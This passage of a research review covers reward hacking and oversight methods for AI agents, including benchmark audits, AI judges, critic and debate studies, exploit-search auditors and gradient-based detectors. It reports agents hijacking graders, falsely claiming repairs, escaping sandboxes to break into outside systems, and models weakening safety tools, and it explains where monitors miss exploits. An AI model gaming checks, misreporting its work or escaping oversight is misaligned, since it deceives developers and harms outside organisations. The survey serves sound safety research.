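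*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports an audit of eight benchmarks that companies use to rank leading models. Without solving any tasks, the team's agent scored 100% or close to it on six of them, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. Researchers had built these benchmarks and companies had published scores on them, so many qualified people could have examined the grading code. The team's own explanation implies that they didn't, which makes these coverage failures.

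An advantage of this kind of audit is that nobody needs to judge whether a suspicious step is cheating. The agent submits work that does not do the task, and the score shows whether the grader accepts it. But the results show only what an exploit could earn, not how often models use one. The agent may also miss some exploits. The team reports that its detectors found all 50 known issues in a catalogue, but it had kept improving them on that same catalogue until they did, so the result is little evidence that they would find unfamiliar exploits.

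Wang told Buntz that few junior engineers have had to review and audit someone else's code on a really large project. If he is right, a company that starts auditing may struggle to hire people who know how.

### A builder's account of its own checks

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build a benchmark with the robustness against reward hacking that Barber and Denain's interviewees valued most. The benchmark has 20 tasks in which an agent must repair a fault in a running service, such as a workplace chat system, while simulated customers continue to use it. The lead author works at Abundant AI, a start-up.

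Each task went through several rounds of checks. Some AI agents tried to cheat, others looked for unfair flaws in the task or its grader, and the builders patched what the agents found. A scripted correct repair then had to pass, and an agent that did nothing had to fail. These last two runs catch a grader that rejects the correct repair or accepts anything, but most exploits work on graders that do neither.

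In an early version of a task built by Fu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 attacked the part of the system that ran the grader and ran its own code there instead of completing the task. They blame their own construction of the task, which left out some of the submission requirements. They also noticed reward hacking in many other early versions, especially poorly built ones. The attack supports the worry about SWE-bench Verified's unfair tests, because a defect that blocks honest work can push an agent towards an exploit.

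In another test, Fu and colleagues changed one task so that a hidden process restored the fault about once a second and no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the problem after making a test change that worked because it fell within the one-second gap. A reviewer reading those transcripts would have seen an agent check its work and get a good result. The grader accepted the report as a correct diagnosis but still failed all 11 runs, because it also measured the service afterwards.

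For the final version, four AI judges rated the 3,000 transcripts on a scale of suspicion for reward hacking. Transcripts above a low threshold counted as suspicious, including those with questionable actions that made no difference to the result. A higher threshold identified deliberate strategies for passing the checks without making the intended repair. The percentages in the table cover the 2,272 transcripts that all four judges scored.

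| Judge | Flagged at either level | Flagged as deliberate exploit | Refused to judge, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% | 138 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% | 696 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% | 11 |

The two judges, Opus 5 and Astra, disagreed on at least 53.3% of the transcripts, even if Astra flagged every transcript that Opus 5 did. Cohen's kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.12 to 0.67. *BaitBench* found far more agreement, but its prompt named the shortcut the judges had to look for.

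Part of the disagreement is over how suspicious a transcript must be before a judge flags it. Astra and Opus 5.5 had a kappa of only 0.20, yet their suspicion scores ranked the transcripts in a similar order (correlation 0.85). Astra flagged many things as suspicious that Opus 5.5 rated acceptable. If two developers each used one of these judges to cancel rewards, they would therefore train their policies on very different data.

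Fu and colleagues caution that these results don't show which judge is more accurate. Astra may be catching exploits that the others fail to recognise, or it may be raising hundreds of false alarms. All four judges are recent models, so outdated technology doesn't explain the disagreement. Opus 5.5 also declined to judge almost a quarter of the transcripts, which leaves a gap in coverage however accurate it is on the rest.

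The paper also cites measurements of graders that accept bad work, which the SWE-bench audits mostly did not provide. You Wang, Pradel and Liu found that 7.8% of patches on SWE-bench counted as correct although they failed the developers' test suite. In *SWE-Marathon*, a benchmark of very long programming tasks, Desai and colleagues found that the checks were bypassed in 10.2% of runs. Fu and colleagues describe the equivalent failure in their field as a health check that passes on a broken system.

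### How much a measurement can depend on recognised cheating

METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending only on how METR scored cheating. The estimate is lower when cheating runs count as failures than when they count as successes.

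METR did not regard these figures as robust, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the 270-hour estimate should not be taken literally. The range also reflects only the cheating that METR recognised. A run with an unrecognised exploit counts as an ordinary success under any of the scoring rules, so even 11.3 hours could be too high.

### The breaches of summer 2026

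In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment during a hacking evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* (2026), writes that the evaluation ran without meaningful supervision and that OpenAI took more than a week to notice. Hugging Face's technical report, which he quotes, reconstructs about 17,600 actions over four and a half days and concludes that the agents were trying to steal the evaluation's solutions. METR's investigation concluded that their main aim was to understand how the scorer worked. Anthropic then searched its own past evaluations and found that a misunderstanding had left 141,006 runs with open internet access, and that in three of them its models had broken into real organisations. On these accounts,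 the conduct went unnoticed because nobody was watching, not because a reviewer mistook it for legitimate work. Anthropic discovered its cases only when it had a reason to look back. OpenAI also left its agents unattended despite a known danger. Mowshowitz writes that the company had received repeated warnings and that its models had regularly broken out of their test environments before.

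## Trials of methods that help reviewers or do not depend on recognition

Closer monitoring would have exposed the breaches of 2026, but it does little to help reviewers who mistake an exploit for ordinary work. They need someone to point out the flaw, or a sign of cheating they can notice without understanding the exploit.

### Models that point out flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to criticise summaries. In one example, the passage is about a quiet king who does all the work himself and turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. A summary describes the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the criticism is that it should have mentioned the game.

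Labellers were asked to list every flaw they could find in a summary, with no time limit. In half of the reviews, they also saw eight criticisms written by the model. The summaries came from the model, from people working honestly, and from people who had deliberately planted a hard-to-detect flaw. With the criticisms, labellers found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They found the planted flaws 45% of the time with the criticisms and 27% without them.

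Saunders and colleagues asked the people who had planted the flaws to check the labellers' criticisms, because labellers who accepted whatever the model suggested would also have listed more flaws. These checkers judged 71% of the criticisms valid when labellers had the model's help and 73% when they did not, so the extra criticisms were about as good as the others.

Even with help, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws. They had instructions to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so some of the improvement probably came from pointing them to sentences they had skipped rather than from helping them recognize flaws in sentences they had read.

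The same model wrote the summaries and the criticisms, as would happen if a developer had the policy review its own work. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but they improved even faster at criticising them. The models could sometimes tell that a summary was flawed without producing a criticism that explained the flaw, so a reviewer who relied on their criticisms would not hear about it. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them closes as models grow.

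In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tried the idea on data from ChatGPT's training. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The contractors checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, then ranked several criticisms of the altered code. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write criticisms that would rank highly.

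In one case, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a particular folder. Its code checked that the file's path began with the folder's name. CriticGPT pointed out that files in another folder with a similar name would also pass. A programmer who had never seen this mistake might find the check sensible and approve it, but could easily confirm the problem once someone described it. Jan Leike, a co-author of both studies, had such cases in mind when he argued that judging a suspected bug is easier than finding one.

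For comparison, contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT wrote their own criticisms. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on a typical example. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' misses mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and least to the difficulty of the bugs. CriticGPT therefore seems to have helped with recognizing bugs, but it probably helped more by checking the code more thoroughly.

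Critics trained only on code without inserted bugs did much worse, probably because the contractors agreed less about which criticism was better when they had no known bug to check it against. A developer can't insert an exploit that nobody has thought of, so it is unclear how much this kind of training would help with such exploits.

### "Flawless" answers and invented bugs

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Most of this data was not code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the criticism. In 24% of these cases, that contractor agreed that CriticGPT had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without any criticism, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

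This is good evidence that a critic can find faults that a reviewer of training data missed, but the two percentages can't be compared directly. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, so it isn't the error rate of the "flawless" data, while the 6% apparently covers "flawless" answers in general. A critic that picked out the worst answers would raise the percentage even if its explanations were useless. Some contractors may also have lowered their ratings just because they saw a criticism.

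The contractors had to review about four flagged answers for each serious problem they confirmed. Critics also invent bugs. The more problems a critic lists, the more likely it is to include a real one, but also the more likely it is to include quibbles and bugs that don't exist. CriticGPT invented fewer than ChatGPT did but many more than people did, and McAleese and colleagues consider the rate still quite high. They could adjust the balance by generating 28 criticisms and choosing the one with the highest value of

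score from the reward model + k × number of passages criticised

A larger k produces more thorough criticisms but also more false claims. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's criticisms caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones, since they often deleted comments. But a contractor who doesn't understand an exploit might delete the comment that describes it.

The code in these tests was short, and no policy had trained against the critic. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy but did not test this. They warn that a critic can introduce consistent biases of its own. Such a bias in the labels would act like Ana's blind spot about copied fixes, and a model trained on those labels could learn it.

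### When debate helps a weaker judge

A reviewer who can't see the flaw may also be unable to tell when a criticism is false. In a debate, another model can answer the criticism.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model argue for different answers to questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Each debater wrote up to 150 words in each of three rounds, and a tool marked the quotations that matched the story exactly. The researchers compared this with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one of the two answers, and that answer is wrong half the time.

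| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the one that a preference model rated most convincing. This made judges less accurate in consultancy but more accurate in debates, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the opponent. This result favours debate as a training method, since a policy trained on a judge's approval tends to become more persuasive.

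The judges in this study lacked information, not skill. A reviewer who has time to read only a small part of a 130-step transcript also lacks information, and could benefit from two opposing readers who have to support their claims with verified quotations. But a reviewer who has read the whole transcript and mistaken a recovered commit for housekeeping already has the information.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with and without an information gap between the debaters and the judge. It used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges, three of them weaker than the debater. Debate beat consultancy on every set. When only the debaters could read the source text, debate also beat an unaided judge, though not a judge who had the text. When everyone had the same information,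 as in mathematics and logic, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

In another test, the consultant chose which answer to defend, and the judge believed it as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates, judges were better at rejecting a wrong choice but did slightly worse when the choice was right. If a policy treats copying a fix as legitimate, a single adviser of the same kind would probably pass that view on to the reviewer, while an opponent would at least give the reviewer a reason to doubt it.

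Debate therefore looks more useful against coverage failures than against recognition failures. Kenton and colleagues remain optimistic about debate, partly because developers mostly train models to answer questions, so judging debates is unfamiliar to them and they could learn to do it better.

More recent results are still mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Their position resembles that of a reviewer who believes an exploit is normal practice. After a debate, the accuracy of human judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. Groups who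 cast weighted votes did better, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both are real improvements, but guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%.

Model judges usually gained little. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. When panels of identical models discussed a case, a lone member with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone member with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed when the panel contained different models. A group of similar reviewers might therefore talk the only one who recognises an exploit out of reporting it.

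*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a situation closer to training, in which a weaker judge has to reward a stronger model's answer. The judge sees the problem and the answer. In a debate, it also sees a critic's argument. The paper finds that debate helps the judge.

This is less certain to last once the debaters train against the judge. Debate training with Gemini models prevented a collapse in accuracy, but some of the critic models won with overlong or invented objections. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved mathematical accuracy while the debaters learned to hack the judge.

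### Models that search for exploits

A model can look for exploits in the environment before the policy does, instead of criticising finished work. Xiaomi's hack agent and the Berkeley agent both did this. *Investigating reward hacking*, a report from EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, gives an idea of how well this approach works for unfamiliar exploits.

The researchers built about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own flawed grader, and there is also a grader meant to be secure. Some flaws are trivial, such as a grader that passes any program containing a particular comment. The problem descriptions include hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, that could in principle let a model work out the flaw.

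The researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt told them to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at catching exploits they could already find, with a few exceptions.

Even with practice and hints, these inspectors missed about two-thirds of the exploits. They are small models by the standards of late 2026, and a leading model would presumably do better. But a developer who stops repairing environments when the inspector finds nothing more, as Xiaomi did, has dealt only with the exploits that the inspector can find, and the policy may still be able to find many others.

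As a side effect of the fine-tuning, GPT-OSS exploited the graders in about 25% of cases without being told to, while Qwen did so in less than 5%. Training a separate copy for inspection would therefore be safer than teaching the policy itself to find exploits.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a model, the *Hacker*, to find exploits and a detector, the *Auditor*, to catch them. The Hacker is trained to get high scores from a fixed reward model while evading the Auditor. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations, not the text itself, to estimate the probability A that an answer is genuine.

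To train the Auditor, Beigi and colleagues used answers that people had preferred as examples of genuine work. As examples of exploits, they used Hacker answers that scored higher than the preferred answer but did not resemble it in the ways that had set it apart from a rejected one. After this contest, they stopped updating the Auditor and used it in ordinary training, where a policy's reward was

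R × A^γ

R is the reward model's score, and γ controls how sharply suspicion reduces the reward. With γ set to 3, as it was for coding tasks, an answer with an A of 0.9 keeps 73% of its reward, and one with an A of 0.2 keeps less than 1%.

With Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training produced programs that gamed the tests 56.9% of the time. With the Auditor, that fell to 18.4%, and the policy also solved slightly more problems on separate tests (38.4% against 37.1%). Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers, without the Auditor, reduced gaming to 32.3%, so the Hacker's discoveries were useful by themselves.

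The Auditor detected some kinds of exploits it had not trained on better than others. An Auditor trained on excessive agreement with users detected padded answers well, and one trained on padded answers detected excessive agreement well, with AUCs of 0.75–0.77. On code gaming, the same two Auditors scored only 0.58 and 0.55, barely better than guessing, while an Auditor trained on code gaming scored 0.84.

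Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that flaws in the preference data may need a different remedy. If people preferred an answer because they had missed an exploit in it, the Auditor could learn to treat that exploit as genuine work. GPT-4 identified the programs that had gamed the tests, so any exploit it missed would have made the method look more successful than it was.

### The policy as its own inspector

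A copy of the policy has all the policy's information about Git's raw storage, and a developer can update the copy as training proceeds. This largely removes the capability gap. The developer can also check the copy's reports of exploits, instead of trusting them, by having the copy submit each exploit to the grader. A high score for work that doesn't do the task shows that the grader is exploitable.

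If the copy reports that it found nothing, that does not prove the environment has no exploit. The copy may have made a few dozen attempts, whereas the policy will make thousands during training. It may also treat an exploit as legitimate, as the policy does, and so leave it out of the report. Or it may not cooperate, like Anthropic's reward-hacking model, which weakened a safety tool. Even a cooperative model may fail to put a flaw into words, as the models that critiqued summaries did.

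Developers therefore have good reason to use the policy, or an equally strong model, as a source of exploits to test, but much less reason to rely on its approval. A different model of similar ability may flag things the policy classifies as normal, though strong models make similar mistakes, which limits how much this helps.

### Hidden tests and recomputation

A reviewer who can't tell how an attempt passed can still check whether it would pass a different test. In EleutherAI's experiments, both a flawed grader and a secure one scored each program. The difference between the two scores measures how much reward the policy gets for work that should have failed.

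In one of EleutherAI's training runs, this difference grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Many of the programs that contributed to it were honest attempts with bugs that the flawed grader didn't test for, rather than exploits. Developers should want to know about both, since both earn undeserved reward, but the difference alone doesn't distinguish them.

Hidden tests and judges that solve the problem themselves before grading both miss any exploit that leads to a correct result. For example, a bug fix copied from a project's later history passes whatever tests the original fix passes. Hidden tests also miss mistakes they share with the visible tests. If a developer repeatedly chooses between versions of the policy by their hidden-test scores, the policy gradually becomes optimized for those tests too.

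Rerunning a task in a changed environment can reveal copying. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) hid the answers to mathematics problems in the problems' ID numbers and trained policies that learned to use them. They then replaced the hidden answer with a wrong one, which would make a policy fail if it relied on the ID number but not if it had solved the problem.

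To check the fix for the old bug, a developer could rerun the task without the later commits. A reviewer wouldn't have to understand the policy's Git commands to see that the policy could no longer fix the bug. But someone would first have to suspect that the policy had used the later commits, and a single failed rerun could be due to chance.

### Sudden gains

A sudden rise in reward can help reviewers decide where to look. If a policy has failed a group of tasks for 500 steps and then learns to pass nearly all of them within 20, a developer can read the transcripts from those tasks first.

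The training curves in the study by Beigi and colleagues suggest that a developer who watched only the reward would probably have noticed when the policy learned to game coding tests, but not when it learned to agree too readily with users. In the coding case, the reward rose sharply while true performance fell below its starting level. In the other case, reward and true performance moved together for a long time and separated only late in training.

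Honest learning can also cause a sudden jump, and an exploit that the policy has used from the beginning won't cause one. The alarm only starts a search, so the reviewer still has to recognise the exploit in the transcripts. But the reviewer knows roughly when something changed and can compare transcripts from before and after.

### Measuring how much reasoning an answer needed

Cheating often takes less reasoning than solving the task. Wang and colleagues base a test on this, called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), which is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name with 517 invented transcripts. The researchers cut off the policy's written reasoning at several points, make it answer immediately, and record its average reward at each point. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of these averages.

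Suppose Wang and colleagues stop the reasoning after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. A policy that is working out the answer might get average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1. A policy that has read the answer from the ID number might get 0.8 at the first stop and 1 at the rest. The score is the area under the curve of these rewards, which is roughly their average, so the two policies score about 0.32 and 0.96. The policy that cheated scores higher even if its full reasoning looks sensible. Wang and colleagues flag scores above the policy's average before training, when they assume it was not yet cheating.

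The researchers tested TRACE on a Qwen policy with 3 billion parameters that had trained on problems with leaked answers. In mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter judge that read the reasoning. On code, it reached about 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter judge stayed below 0.1 because the policy's explanations looked sound. The researchers could also discover which flaw the policy was using by grouping responses by TRACE score and comparing the text of the groups.

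These judges are from 2024, and a current one might do better. The test would also miss exploits that take as much work as the task itself. For example, recovering a lost commit from Git's raw storage could well take more steps than fixing a simple bug. The test also has nothing to cut off when a policy skips the written reasoning, as one of the smaller policies did. It could also raise false alarms, because a policy that has become very good at a kind of problem may reach the answer early too.

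### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, look for evidence inside the policy. For each response, they calculate a *gradient*, which describes how the policy's parameters would have to change to make the response more likely. They compress the gradients from a few selected layers into a short list of numbers, the *fingerprint*. They reason that solving a problem and exploiting a flaw involve different computations, so their fingerprints should differ.

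An algorithm sorts the fingerprints into two groups. A reviewer reads the 16 responses closest to the centre of each group and decides which group is cheating. Each remaining response then gets a suspicion score

S = e^(−c) / (e^(−c) + e^(−h))

where c is its squared distance from the centre of the cheating group and h is its squared distance from the centre of the honest one. If c is 0.5 and h is 1.5, S is about 0.73.

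On code, this method had an F1 score of around 80%, compared with about 60% for the reasoning-effort test and 10% for a judge reading the text. On logic puzzles, the figures were about 80%, 60% and 40%, though GPT-5 supplied the reference labels for the puzzles. Wang and colleagues also used the method's scores to select responses for further training, which reduced cheating and improved performance on the real task.

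The reviewer has to read only 32 responses, which leaves far more time for each one. But the method still depends on recognition, because the reviewer has to see that one of the two groups is cheating. In the experiments, strong language models made this judgment. A reviewer who sees nothing wrong with either group still learns that the policy may have two different ways of earning the reward, and can ask a specialist to explain the difference.

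Detection got worse once more than 90% of responses were exploits, because the sorting algorithm tends to form groups of more equal size. For the same reason, an exploit that appears in only 1% of responses probably wouldn't get a group of its own.

### Training a model to admit shortcuts

Siegel and Turpin, writing for Scale AI, describe a method that leaves the exploit in place but trains the model to disclose it. Their experiments use prompts with a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. Training rewards answering A, even when A is wrong. Ordinary models learn to choose A and argue for it without mentioning the professor's influence.

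In *verbalization fine-tuning*, researchers train the model to acknowledge in its reasoning when a cue affects its answer. The fine-tuned models also learned to exploit the cues, but they almost always disclosed doing so. Siegel and Turpin, who evaluated the method on cues that had not appeared in the fine-tuning, report that it generalises.

If the policy honestly discloses what it did, the reviewer doesn't have to work it out. But the policy may not disclose something it doesn't treat as a shortcut, and the reviewer still has to object to what it does disclose. Poolside's model wrote that it was looking for a reference implementation, which many programmers would consider acceptable. Training will also favour responses that disclose less if the developer reduces the reward after every disclosure.

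### Repair, rewind and retrain

When a developer finds an exploit, the obvious response is to repair the environment and continue training. People disagree about whether repeating this enough times would produce an honest policy.

In the most careful version, the developer tracks a measure of reward hacking that is not part of the reward, such as the output of a detector that runs on the policy's activations. If the measure rises, the developer stops the run and looks at the tasks the policy has recently begun to pass. After finding the flaw, the developer fixes it in every environment that has it and builds a detector for the exploit. The developer then restarts training from a copy of the policy saved before the cheating began.

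The best argument for this procedure is that rewinding removes what the policy learned from the exploit, including any wider bad habits, whereas a later penalty might only teach it to hide them. The measure also doesn't affect the reward, so the reward doesn't steer the policy towards exploits that the measure misses. A single repair, such as removing later commits, can close the same route in thousands of environments.

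The developer's decisions still cause some selection for exploits that the measure misses. Suppose each run has a 60% chance of ending with an exploit that the measure detects, a 10% chance of ending with one that it misses, and a 30% chance of staying honest. A developer who rewinds after every alarm will eventually keep a run that raised none. That run has a 75% chance (30 out of 40) of being honest, up from 30% for a single run, but also a 25% chance of containing an undetected exploit, up from 10%. The procedure is clearly worthwhile in this example, but the developer should trust the lack of an alarm less than the single-run percentages suggest. Repairs could improve the odds further if they also close routes that the measure would have missed.

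The opposing argument is that there are too many exploits to patch. A policy that can browse the internet, run programs and work for days has far more options than one that answers mathematics problems. Each new generation of models also searches those options more thoroughly, while people still patch exploits by hand. On this view, the policy is doing what training rewards, and the problem is that the reward doesn't fully capture what people want. To patch the reward completely, people would have to decide every borderline case in advance.

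Some of the evidence supports this side. Lyu and colleagues and Poolside each blocked one exploit and then found others.

The proposed alternative is a defence that improves along with the policy. The grader would train against the policy, record past exploits and generate new tests, while expensive audits of random transcripts would check for anything it had missed. The policy could also earn a reward by reporting a broken task, with evidence that someone can check, instead of cheating. But even with a stronger grader, somebody must still specify what people want in borderline cases. The Auditor's results also suggest that a detector trained against one kind of exploit may detect similar kinds but miss a very different one, as the Auditor did with code gaming.

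The two sides disagree partly because they have different time scales in mind. To be useful, repair has to leave honest work as the easier way to earn the reward, but it doesn't have to remove every exploit. For a policy of a given strength, this may take a manageable number of fixes. The worry is that a stronger policy will need another round of fixes, and that the rounds will get longer.

Developers could test this by counting the new exploits found in each round of repair as policies get stronger and the environments stay the same. They would need to include exploits found through hidden tests or reruns, because the count would also fall if reviewers stopped recognising exploits.
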